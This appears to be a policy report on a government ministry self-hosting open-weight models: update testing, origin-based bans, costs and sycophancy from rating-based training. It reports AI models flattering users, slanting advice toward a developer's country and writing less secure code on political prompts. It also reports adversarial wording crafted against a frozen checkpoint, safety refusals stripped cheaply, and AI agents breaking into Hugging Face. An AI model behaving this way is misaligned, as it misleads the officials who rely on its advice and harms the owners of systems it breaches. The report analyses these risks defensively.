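An operator that stays with one checkpoint can pool its test results over time. Suppose the finance ministry runs 100 new matched case files through the model every quarter. After a year it has 400 results for the same model and can measure any gap more precisely. If a host had changed the model between quarters, the results might describe four different models, and pooling them could mislead.

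Staff also accumulate experience with a model that stays the same. An economist who has learned that the model overestimates the revenue from new taxes by about a tenth can keep subtracting a tenth. If a parliamentary committee asks in three years why the ministry backed a tax, the ministry can give the same model the same documents and see what range of advice it produces.

A developer cannot tune a model to a dispute that has not yet begun. If a model was released in January and a trade dispute began in March, the developer may have given the model a general preference for its home country's arguments, but could not have tuned it to the concessions under discussion. A checkpoint released in June could have been tuned to them, because its developer had three months to follow the dispute. The ministry should therefore avoid updating during a negotiation unless its current model has a serious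 fault.

### What it costs

The weights contain nothing about events after the developer collected its training text. In 2028 a checkpoint from 2026 will describe the tax rates and treaties of 2026 as current. The ministry can supply newer documents with each question, but the model will fill any gaps in them from its old knowledge. If a neighbouring country repeals its digital tax in 2027 and the documents omit this, the model may go on citing that tax as a successful precedent.

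Known faults also remain in a self-hosted model. The maker of ordinary software can send out a patch when someone finds a flaw, but Zingg and colleagues find no simple and robust equivalent for language models. Methods that take less computing, such as further safety training or unlearning (training a model to forget something), don't hold up well, and a lasting repair would probably mean retraining. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or repair copies others have downloaded, and may not know who has them. Nobody is obliged to notify the ministry of faults, so someone there has to follow reports of them.

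While the ministry decides whether to update, it can still block a known bad input with its own software. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer cannot enforce filters on copies that other people run, since users can remove them. That matters when the risk comes from the user, but a ministry that wants a filter will leave it on.

A frozen checkpoint also gives attackers a fixed target, because anyone can download the same file and search for wording that misleads the model. According to Zingg and colleagues, attackers who know a model's weights can attack it more effectively. The other side in the trade dispute could redraft a proposal until its own copy of the model summarised the proposal without mentioning an awkward clause, then send the ministry that draft. It would first have to know which checkpoint the ministry uses, so the ministry has good reason not to announce it. The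 ministry's further training makes its copy a little different, but probably not different enough to rely on for protection.

### What a new checkpoint brings back

Each new release reflects new choices about training text, example replies and refusals, so updating exposes the user to the developer's training-time influence again. The Thomson team's two original Qwen checkpoints had very different neutrality scores, which suggests that the change can be large even within one model family, although the two also differ greatly in size.

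The developer delivers all these changes in one file, so the ministry cannot accept the new model's better arithmetic without also accepting its new way of describing trade disputes. It can delay the update, skip it, or switch to another developer's model, which also contains that developer's choices. Self-hosting therefore lets the operator decide when to update but not what the update contains, except for what it can correct by further training.

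### An update, step by step

Suppose the developer of the ministry's model publishes a new version. The ministry could handle it as follows.

1. Obtain the file, and read the new version's licence, which may differ from the old one.
2. Check the hash, the file format and any code that comes with the model.
3. Run the old tests on both versions, along with new matched questions.
4. Repeat the ministry's own training on the new version, then run the tests again.
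5. Run the two versions side by side on real work for several weeks, with officials relying only on the old one.
6. Have a named official approve the change and sign a record of the hash, the licence and the test results.
7. Keep the old version, with the software that runs it, ready to return to service.

If the ministry takes both the file and the hash from one website, anyone who controls that website can replace both, and the check will still pass. The ministry should compare the hash with one the developer has published elsewhere, or check the developer's digital signature, a code that only the holder of the developer's secret key can produce.

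The ministry needs new test questions as well as old ones because the old ones may have leaked into the new model's training data. This is less likely if the ministry has run its tests only on its own machines than if it has sent them to a hosted model.

Low-rank training does not carry over to a new version, because the ministry trained its small matrices to correct the old checkpoint's weights. If the new model's weight matrices have a different shape, the small matrices won't fit. If the shape is the same, the software may load them without an error, but they could have almost any effect on the new model. The ministry should therefore store its training examples, which it can use again with any model. Repeating a light fine-tune is cheap, but an operator that retrains as heavily as Thomson Reuters did would have to pay for a similar run at each update.

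Testing the old and new models on the same files shows what the update changed. In an invented example, a ministry has 400 case files about a hostile trade measure, each written twice, once naming the developer's home country and once naming a similar country.

| Memos recommending retaliation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Against the developer's home country | 200 of 400 | 176 of 400 |
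| Against the other country | 208 of 400 | 210 of 400 |
| Gap | 2 points | 8.5 points |

A test that counted only how often the model recommended retaliation would show a small fall, from 51% to 48%. The matched files show that the whole fall comes from memos about the developer's home country. Suppose the recommendation changed in 60 of those memos, 42 away from retaliation and 18 towards it, and in 42 of the memos about the other country, 20 away and 22 towards. If the two sets of changes are independent, the 95% interval for how much the gap between the two countries' retaliation rates widened is about 2 to 11 points. The ministry has reason to keep the old version for the trade dispute, even if it adopts the new one for drafting and translation.

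The ministry should also compare each new version with the first one it approved. If it rejects only updates that widen the gap by more than 5 points, five updates that each widen it by 4 points would all pass, and together they would widen it by 20. This could happen without anyone at the developer planning it. To make the comparison, the ministry must still be able to run the first version, so it has to keep the old software and compatible chips as well as the model file.

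Running the old and new models side by side can catch problems that nobody wrote a test for. If the new model's memos on real papers are shorter, or stop mentioning the World Trade Organization, officials can investigate before anyone acts on them. But it doubles the computing for the weeks both are running, and officials have to read two memos for each paper. The ministry could limit the comparison to a sample of papers that includes every large decision.

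### Closed successors and new licences

An operator can update only if someone publishes a suitable new version. In September 2025 Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only as a hosted service, though it still published other models, including the one that Thomson Reuters later retrained. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people and companies based in the European Union, except as users of products that others build on it. The 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 had no such restriction, so a firm based in the EU that had built on that model could keep using it but could not simply move to Llama 4.

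A change of leadership can also put the supply of new models in doubt. The chip company Nvidia publishes open-weight models called Nemotron, and its chief executive Jensen Huang campaigned for open models until he resigned in November 2026. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports concern among developers about whether his successor will continue the policy, though Nvidia has not announced a retreat from it.

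### The US order against DeepSeek

A government can also rule out a model because of where it comes from. On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order relied on the same 2018 supply-chain act as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. It had been in force since 24 July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates it to 26 June. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, which give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

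Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service and apps, which store data in China, send users' questions and the model's replies to servers there, and have security flaws. An agency running the downloaded weights on an isolated network would avoid nearly all of these problems. Only the department's warning that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content applies to the weights themselves. But the order covers products developed by DeepSeek and isn't limited to the hosted service, so it appears to cover self-hosted copies too. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries took the narrower step of blocking access to DeepSeek's service on government computers.

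The American order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That probably includes R1 1776, which an American company made from DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship. It is less clear whether a model trained only on DeepSeek's outputs counts. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors must make a reasonable search for such products in their work for civilian agencies, including those from subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days. A contractor that doesn't know which base model its software vendor used will find this difficult.

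Agencies can ask for exceptions, for example if removal would harm a critical task. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) puts the deadline at 60 days after the order was issued. Counted from 24 July, that period ended in September, weeks before the public could read the order. The order doesn't stop private firms or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

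The restriction could spread to other Chinese models. The House committees' November report recommended banning all of them from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but Congress had not acted on this when the report came out. If a future order applied the DeepSeek wording to Alibaba, it would presumably cover Thomson, despite all its retraining. The report also concluded that no American open-weight models match the Chinese ones on price and performance, Yeni Şafak reported, so agencies would have fewer good replacements.

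The finance ministry's own government could issue a similar order, perhaps under pressure from an ally. The downloaded file would still work, but officials would not be allowed to use it. The ministry can prepare by keeping a tested checkpoint from a second country ready, because there may be no time to test one after the order. DHS, for example, told agencies to remove DeepSeek immediately.

### Who owns the main download site

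Most operators get their models from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Nvidia says the site hosts more than 3 million models and promises to keep it open to the whole industry, without requiring developers to use Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

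A new owner of Hugging Face cannot change the models that operators have already downloaded, but it could affect their next update by making rivals' models harder to find or making the site work best with its own chips. It would also learn much about the site's users. In *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Axios expects Nvidia to gain insight into which models are trending and which datasets customers download. A ministry that downloads a checkpoint through an official account reveals to the site's owner which model it is considering, so it might prefer to ask a university or a national computing centre to download several models at once.

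Relying on Hugging Face carries some risks regardless of who owns it. It is already an American company that must obey American orders, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into part of its systems. An operator can protect itself against both risks by keeping its own copies of every checkpoint it uses or might want later. Storage costs little compared with the chips needed to run a model.

### Whether relying on others' checkpoints is a dead end

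*Project Greenhouse*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Waterloo, argues that an operator cannot count on new releases under the same licence. Later models may stay closed, come with stricter terms or concentrate on abilities the operator doesn't need. The operator can still train its old checkpoint further, but it cannot rebuild the model with a different data mixture, training objective or design, because the developer did not release the materials needed. The researchers' answer is to train models from scratch with public data and code.

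The Thomson team replies that continued training can replace the developer's releases. An operator could use similar pre-training to update an ageing checkpoint with recent treaties and tax codes, though the team has not yet shown that the method works over many rounds.

Cursor's history supports both sides. It built two releases from one Kimi checkpoint, but switched to training from scratch when it wanted a much larger model, because further training does not normally make a model larger.

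The Waterloo project's results don't yet give a ministry an alternative to relying on model developers. Its first product is a reranker, a small model that sorts search results by relevance. The team trained it from scratch, using only a handful of chips for most of the experiments, and reports that it competes with rerankers built on open-weight models. But the researchers are not trying to build a general-purpose model, and they expect their early search systems to combine open and closed parts, perhaps with a leading closed model writing the final answer.

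The finance ministry could still benefit from training its own reranker on public data, while keeping someone else's checkpoint for writing the memos. When the ministry's adviser searches a library of trade documents, the reranker helps decide which ones the model reads first, and a slanted reranker could push those that argue for retaliation down the list.

If every developer stopped releasing model weights tomorrow, the ministry's copy would give the same advice next week, and further training and new documents could keep it useful for some time. The ministry could use that time to look for another supplier or join other governments in training a model.

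## The capability gap and the cost of running a copy

An operator that hosts its own model usually has to accept one weaker than the best developer-hosted models, and it pays for machines and staff that a developer would otherwise provide. On most tests the self-hosted model is a few months behind, though the gap may be wider for the kind of memo a finance ministry needs. The cost depends more on the model's size than on how many questions officials ask.

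### How far behind open weights are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

To compute a lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high:

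lag = D − T

Here D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the release date of the closed one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, so the gap in points was sizeable even though the lag in months was short.

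A lag in months also doesn't show how uncertain individual models' scores are. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, wider than the 8-point gap between open and closed models.

The lag describes a model on the day it comes out, and it grows for as long as the operator keeps the model. A ministry that adopts a new checkpoint that is four months behind and keeps it for a year will end up about sixteen months behind. This may be why Epoch's two figures seem inconsistent. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

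The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's hacking index put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models reason about 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind.

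| Test | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows how much the measured capability gap depends on the test. In mid-July it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, according to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking, though it did beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Lambert (2026) argues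 more generally in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which capabilities a model has.

### What the tests miss about advice

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, compared the gap on public tests with the gap on tests whose questions are secret, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's May estimate, the gap would be seven or eight months instead of four. Developers can train towards a well-known test, on purpose or by accident, but not towards one they have never seen.

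Other testing errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score. A ministry with its own copy would avoid that problem only if its engineers ran the model better than the host did.

These tests cover exams, coding and breaking into software, but no index scores policy advice, such as a memo on whether a tax is worth a trade dispute. Language also matters. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 in a large online community of people who run open models themselves. Members cited reliability, privacy and control as reasons for doing so, and closed models' advantages in languages other than English as one deterrent. The models have changed since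 then, but a ministry that works in Finnish or Thai should still test them in that language.

The ministry can measure the gap on its own work. It could take 200 old questions whose papers are already public, have an open-weight and a closed model write a memo on each, and have officials pick the better memo without knowing which model wrote it. Suppose they prefer the closed model's memo in 116 cases, or 58%. The 95% interval is about 51% to 65%, so the closed model is probably better. But officials preferred the open model's memo in the other 84 cases, and the ministry might still choose that model to keep its questions in-house.

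Open-weight models have at least become good enough for paid work. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1, which they say nobody used for economically valuable work.

### Comparing with what an operator can obtain

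Operators should compare an open-weight model with the best closed model available to them. When yaroslavvb made the June comparison, no customer could use Fable 5 because the US government had suspended it five days earlier. Only vetted partners get Mythos 5, and Fable 5's filters pass hacking questions to the older Opus 4.8, so a foreign central bank that wants help defending its payment system should compare GLM-5.3 with Opus 4.8.

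In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this finding as evidence of danger in its November report on Chinese models. The finding also means that defenders without vetted access to Mythos Preview can now download a comparable tool.

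Filters on hacking and biology don't affect most questions about taxes or tariffs. For those questions, the ministry can buy nearly the full capability of the leading closed models, so it gives up several months of progress by using an open-weight model.

### The machines

The size of a model sets the minimum number of chips, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. The calculation is

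chips = number of weights × bits per weight / 8 / memory per chip

rounded up. The division by 8 turns bits into bytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If the operator stores each in 4 bits, the weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes, and need at least 8 chips with 192 gigabytes each, the nominal memory of the Nvidia B200s that Thomson Reuters used. At 8 bits they take up 2,800 gigabytes and need at least 15.

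| Model | Weights | Chips at 4 bits | Chips at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 7 | 13 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 975 billion | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 397 billion | 2 | 3 |
| Inkling, lighter version | 276 billion | 1 | 2 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for every token of the question, the documents and the reply, separately for each user. Eight chips hold 1,536 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 at 4 bits leaves 136 gigabytes for this working memory and the software. That might be enough for a few officials asking short questions, but not for a department that feeds in whole treaties. With 16 chips, the operator would have 1,672 gigabytes left at 4 bits, or 272 at 8 bits.

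The 4-bit copy is riskier than the 8-bit copy because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, while 8 bits can represent 256. A ministry that has retrained its model may need the larger 8-bit copy to keep the effects of that training, since compression alone undid R1 1776's new political answers.

A smaller model avoids most of the expense. Laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of shared memory, announced in May 2026, can run models of about 120 billion weights. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the leading models by a year or less. The Atlantic Council article argues that almost no organisation needs a generalist, and that a small model trained on an organisation's own data will do better at its work. Thomson's improvement on tax research after further training is consistent with this. The argument applies only partly to a finance ministry, because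 a trade dispute can shift within a week from steel quotas to payment systems, and nobody can collect training examples for the next subject in advance.

### What a year costs

Suppose the ministry has 500 officials who each ask ten questions a day, 250 days a year. That is 1.25 million questions a year, and suppose one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 chips can handle them. At about $5 an hour per chip, the rate implied by Thomson Reuters' figures, the chips cost $700,800 a year. Five engineers at an assumed $150,000 each bring the total to about $1.45 million, or $1.16 a question. If a hosted closed model charged 10 cents a question, also an assumed figure, the same work would cost $125,000.

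The ministry pays nearly twelve times as much mainly because its machines stand idle. Officials work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and even in office hours they don't all ask questions at once. A company that hosts models for customers in many countries can keep its machines busy during those hours. The ministry's bill would hardly fall if half the officials stopped using the model, because the weights would take up the same memory. The ministry can at least use the nights to run matched case files and test new checkpoints.

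This is why the low prices of Chinese models can mislead a government that wants to run its own copy. Developers and cloud companies charge up to 30 times more per token for American models than for Chinese ones, according to the House committees' report, but those prices are for hosted services. The committees did not estimate the cost of self-hosting, as Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. In the British tests, the open-weight models were much cheaper to run than the closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but a laboratory can rent machines for only the hours its tests take.

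Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. The people Lee and colleagues studied were mostly enthusiasts, and they complained of a steep learning curve because the software for running models is scattered across many projects that don't always work together. An operator without these skills can hire a company to run the model, but analysts at theCUBE Research warn that this brings back the dependence the operator was trying to end.

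### Chips and export rules

Self-hosting replaces dependence on a company that supplies answers with dependence on companies that supply machines. ICTworks, a site on technology in international development, argues that a government with its own model will still run it on foreign chips, often in foreign data centres. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's rentable data-centre capacity in June 2025. The site also notes that Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of national AI models, ran the company that sells the chips for them.

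The criticism is strongest for governments that train their own models. A government that only runs a downloaded model needs far fewer chips, and the chips in its own building keep working if the seller stops dealing with it, though it would have trouble replacing broken ones or buying more for a larger successor. Rented chips are more vulnerable to a cutoff. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The rule does not target the ministry's country, but it shows that Washington believes it can control remote use of chips.

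On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some large models. According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max meet the size condition. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the data condition as a separate ground for control, which would make the rule much broader.

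The draft exempts open-source technology already public and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology could still leave the country. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, before any final rule, and that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. Public comments closed on 15 November.

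An operator that has already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep it, but its successors might be released late or not at all. They may also be too big for most ministries to run, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, which would need at least 14 to 27 of the same chips at 4 bits per weight.

### Who runs these models now

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House committees' report of 20 November, has the most detailed account of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. Each day, one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting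 only those on which it spent at least $5,000 in computing.

These companies do not quite self-host. Airbnb's models run on an American service provider's machines, and Cursor got its licence for Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company. Both avoid relying on the model's developer but still rely on the owner of the machines. That is reasonable for customer support, but a poor choice for advising a government on its negotiating position.

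Nobody knows how many operators run their own copies. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models, but a single download may serve a whole company or be used only for a brief test. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosted models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes copies on private machines.

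DoorDash's precautions would suit a ministry. Uren notes that the company checks model files against their hashes, allows only safe file formats, and treats everything a model produces as untrusted. DoorDash also told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost at once. A ministry ordered to remove a model immediately, as in the order against DeepSeek, would need to know in advance which of its uses would be slow to move.

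Governments more often build on Western models. Six national projects, including Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, started wholly or partly from models by France's Mistral, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. In the United States, Palantir and Nvidia offer federal agencies a system for running Nemotron models in isolated environments, and the agencies own any weights produced by further training.

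### The House report's recommendations and its critics

The committees want the United States to build its own alternative, with public computing power and shared testing facilities. Their proposed ban on Chinese models in government work would allow narrow waivers. They also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models, Yeni Şafak reported.

The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. Renamed models are harder to trace than equipment, but DoorDash's worst case of six months suggests that removing a model, once found, takes much less time than replacing a telephone network.

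Uren, in a column for Lawfare, calls the report vague about what could go wrong for a company that uses these models. He thinks any AI system, wherever it comes from, could have security problems that ordinary tests miss. He thinks the greater danger is that American developers can't compete on price, and that the committees' best idea is a domestic open-weight programme. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sides with the chairmen. He told Smalley that companies will always neglect security to save money upfront.

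The report contains one specific finding that should worry an operator. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, and a test that never mentioned politics would miss this. The report's other examples mostly concern attackers. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, and an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks. Giving up Chinese models would not protect a ministry from attackers who use them.

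Just before the report came out, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that restrictions on open models would do more harm to innovation and liberty than the models do to security. It acknowledged that the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure is a fair subject for debate. For an operator, a more practical objection to a ban based on origin is that it would treat GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 alike, although GLM-5.2 was far more politically neutral in Thomson Reuters' tests.

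### Closed American or open Chinese

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines whether American organisations have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Governments elsewhere face the same choice, which is harder for them because they may be in dispute with either country. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

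Western alternatives exist but are somewhat less capable. The strongest is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released in July under a licence that permits almost any use. The company has disclosed that some of Inkling's training drew on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, so choosing Inkling does not entirely avoid Chinese influence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, five points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had released two weeks earlier. Mistral comes closest to being a leading open-weight developer outside the United States and China.

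The ministry should choose a model based on which countries have a stake in the question. If its trade dispute is with the United States, using a closed American model could let the other side see its questions or cut off its access. An American open-weight model avoids both risks, but may be slanted in the other side's favour. A Chinese model has a different slant, and China might benefit if the dispute got worse. A French model would be safer on tariffs than on a digital tax, where France has a position of its own. The ministry will probably want two models from different countries, even if the second is six months behind the first.

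### Sorting questions by sensitivity

A ministry can send harmless work to the best hosted model and use a model on its own machines for the rest.

| Kind of question | Example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Public material | Translate a published report on digital taxes | Hosted closed model |
| Internal policy | Compare three designs for the tax on AI companies | Ministry's own copy, on a network with limited internet access |
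| Trade dispute | Estimate the cost of a concession | Ministry's own copy on an air-gapped network |

The material in the middle row is not very secret, but the hosted model's developer would pay the tax. The ministry therefore has a reason to keep that work away from the developer, whatever the contract says about storing data.

Sorting each question separately would leak too much. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 questions that officials ask each working day concern the dispute. If officials or a sorting program mistakenly send 1% of those to the hosted model, two or three leave the ministry each day, or about 625 a year. That is enough to reconstruct much of a negotiating position. Sorting by team is safer, with the dispute team using computers that can't reach a hosted model.

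Questions that are harmless individually can also reveal something as a group. If the rest of the ministry suddenly asks a hosted model for forty summaries of one country's steel law, anyone who sees the requests can probably guess the subject of the next dispute. To avoid this, the ministry could download public documents on a wide range of countries in advance and have its own model summarise the ones it needs.

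The main drawback of this arrangement is that the weaker model gets the questions that matter most. The ministry can partly make up for this by asking the hosted model about methods. An official might ask how economists usually estimate the revenue from a digital tax, then have the ministry's own model apply the method to the secret figures. Sending the hosted model a secret case with the names changed is much riskier, because the size of the economy and the list of goods may still identify the country. The hosted model could also recommend a method that makes the tax look worse, so an economist should check the method against a textbook.

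Sorting questions between a hosted model and the ministry's own copy does not save money by itself. If four-fifths of the questions go to the hosted model at the assumed 10 cents each, the ministry pays $100,000 for them and still pays the full $1.45 million for a copy of Kimi K3 that answers only the rest. It could instead run the lighter version of Inkling on two chips for about $88,000 a year plus staff, but the capability gap would be larger. Or it could share Kimi K3 with the central bank and the foreign and trade ministries, which would cut its cost to about $363,000 and use hours when the model would otherwise be idle.

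The ministry's own copy is also its backup if the hosted service stops, as Fable 5 did overnight in June. The copy would then have to answer five times as many questions as usual, so the ministry needs to plan which work can wait. It could rehearse by switching off the hosted model for a day each quarter and seeing what breaks.

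## The operator's power over its own adviser

Self-hosting protects a ministry from the model's developer, but it also lets the ministry weaken its own adviser. An adviser guards against bad judgment only if it can tell a minister that a plan will fail. An operator that can train a foreign slant out of a model can also train out this kind of disagreement. A leader might do so on purpose, but it can also happen unintentionally if the ministry trains the model on which answers its staff like.

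### How ratings turn into agreement

Suppose the finance ministry puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its model's replies and trains the model on the ratings every few months to improve its memos. This could make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear even when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild preference among raters can grow into a strong habit in the model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. A program first learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and gives each answer a score called its reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an idealised version,

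new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the answer's reward, β measures how hard the training pushes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, officials keep asking for memos on a digital tax that they believe will raise $2 billion, though the evidence suggests $1 billion. Before any tuning, the model accepts the $2 billion figure in 30% of its replies and corrects it in 70%. When officials compare one reply of each kind, they prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. The standard method converts this preference into a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. If all agreeable replies get one score and all corrections get another, each unit of β, the strength of the tuning, multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

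| Training pressure (β) | Replies accepting the error, if 60% prefer agreement | If 52.5% prefer agreement | If 60% prefer the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 34% | 16% |
| 4 | 68% | 39% | 8% |
| 8 | 92% | 49% | 2% |

In the second column, officials chose the correction in two out of five comparisons, yet at a pressure of 4 the model corrects them in less than a third of its replies, and the next round of training would start from that lower rate. The last column shows that the same method makes a model more candid if the raters reward candour.

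Shapira and colleagues found both effects in tests. They had publicly available reward models score replies to factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, comparing 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeable replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

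A ministry can apply the same pressure without training anything if its officials choose their favourite of several models at each update. Even a blind comparison of memos applies this pressure, so it should include questions that contain a known mistake.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments in which 2,405 people discussed personal conflicts with a model or read its replies about them. Participants trusted the flattering replies more and were more willing to use the model again. In the two experiments already reported in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they also rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality. Officials discussing a tax may want reassurance less than people discussing a quarrel do, though a minister whose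 reputation depends on the tax may want it at least as much.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded answers from three large collections of human choices, the data that developers train on, and found a weaker preference for agreeable answers. When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52.5% in the third. These figures resemble the invented ones in the table, but much of the preference was for answers that were right to agree. This is good evidence against the claim that human ratings always teach flattery.

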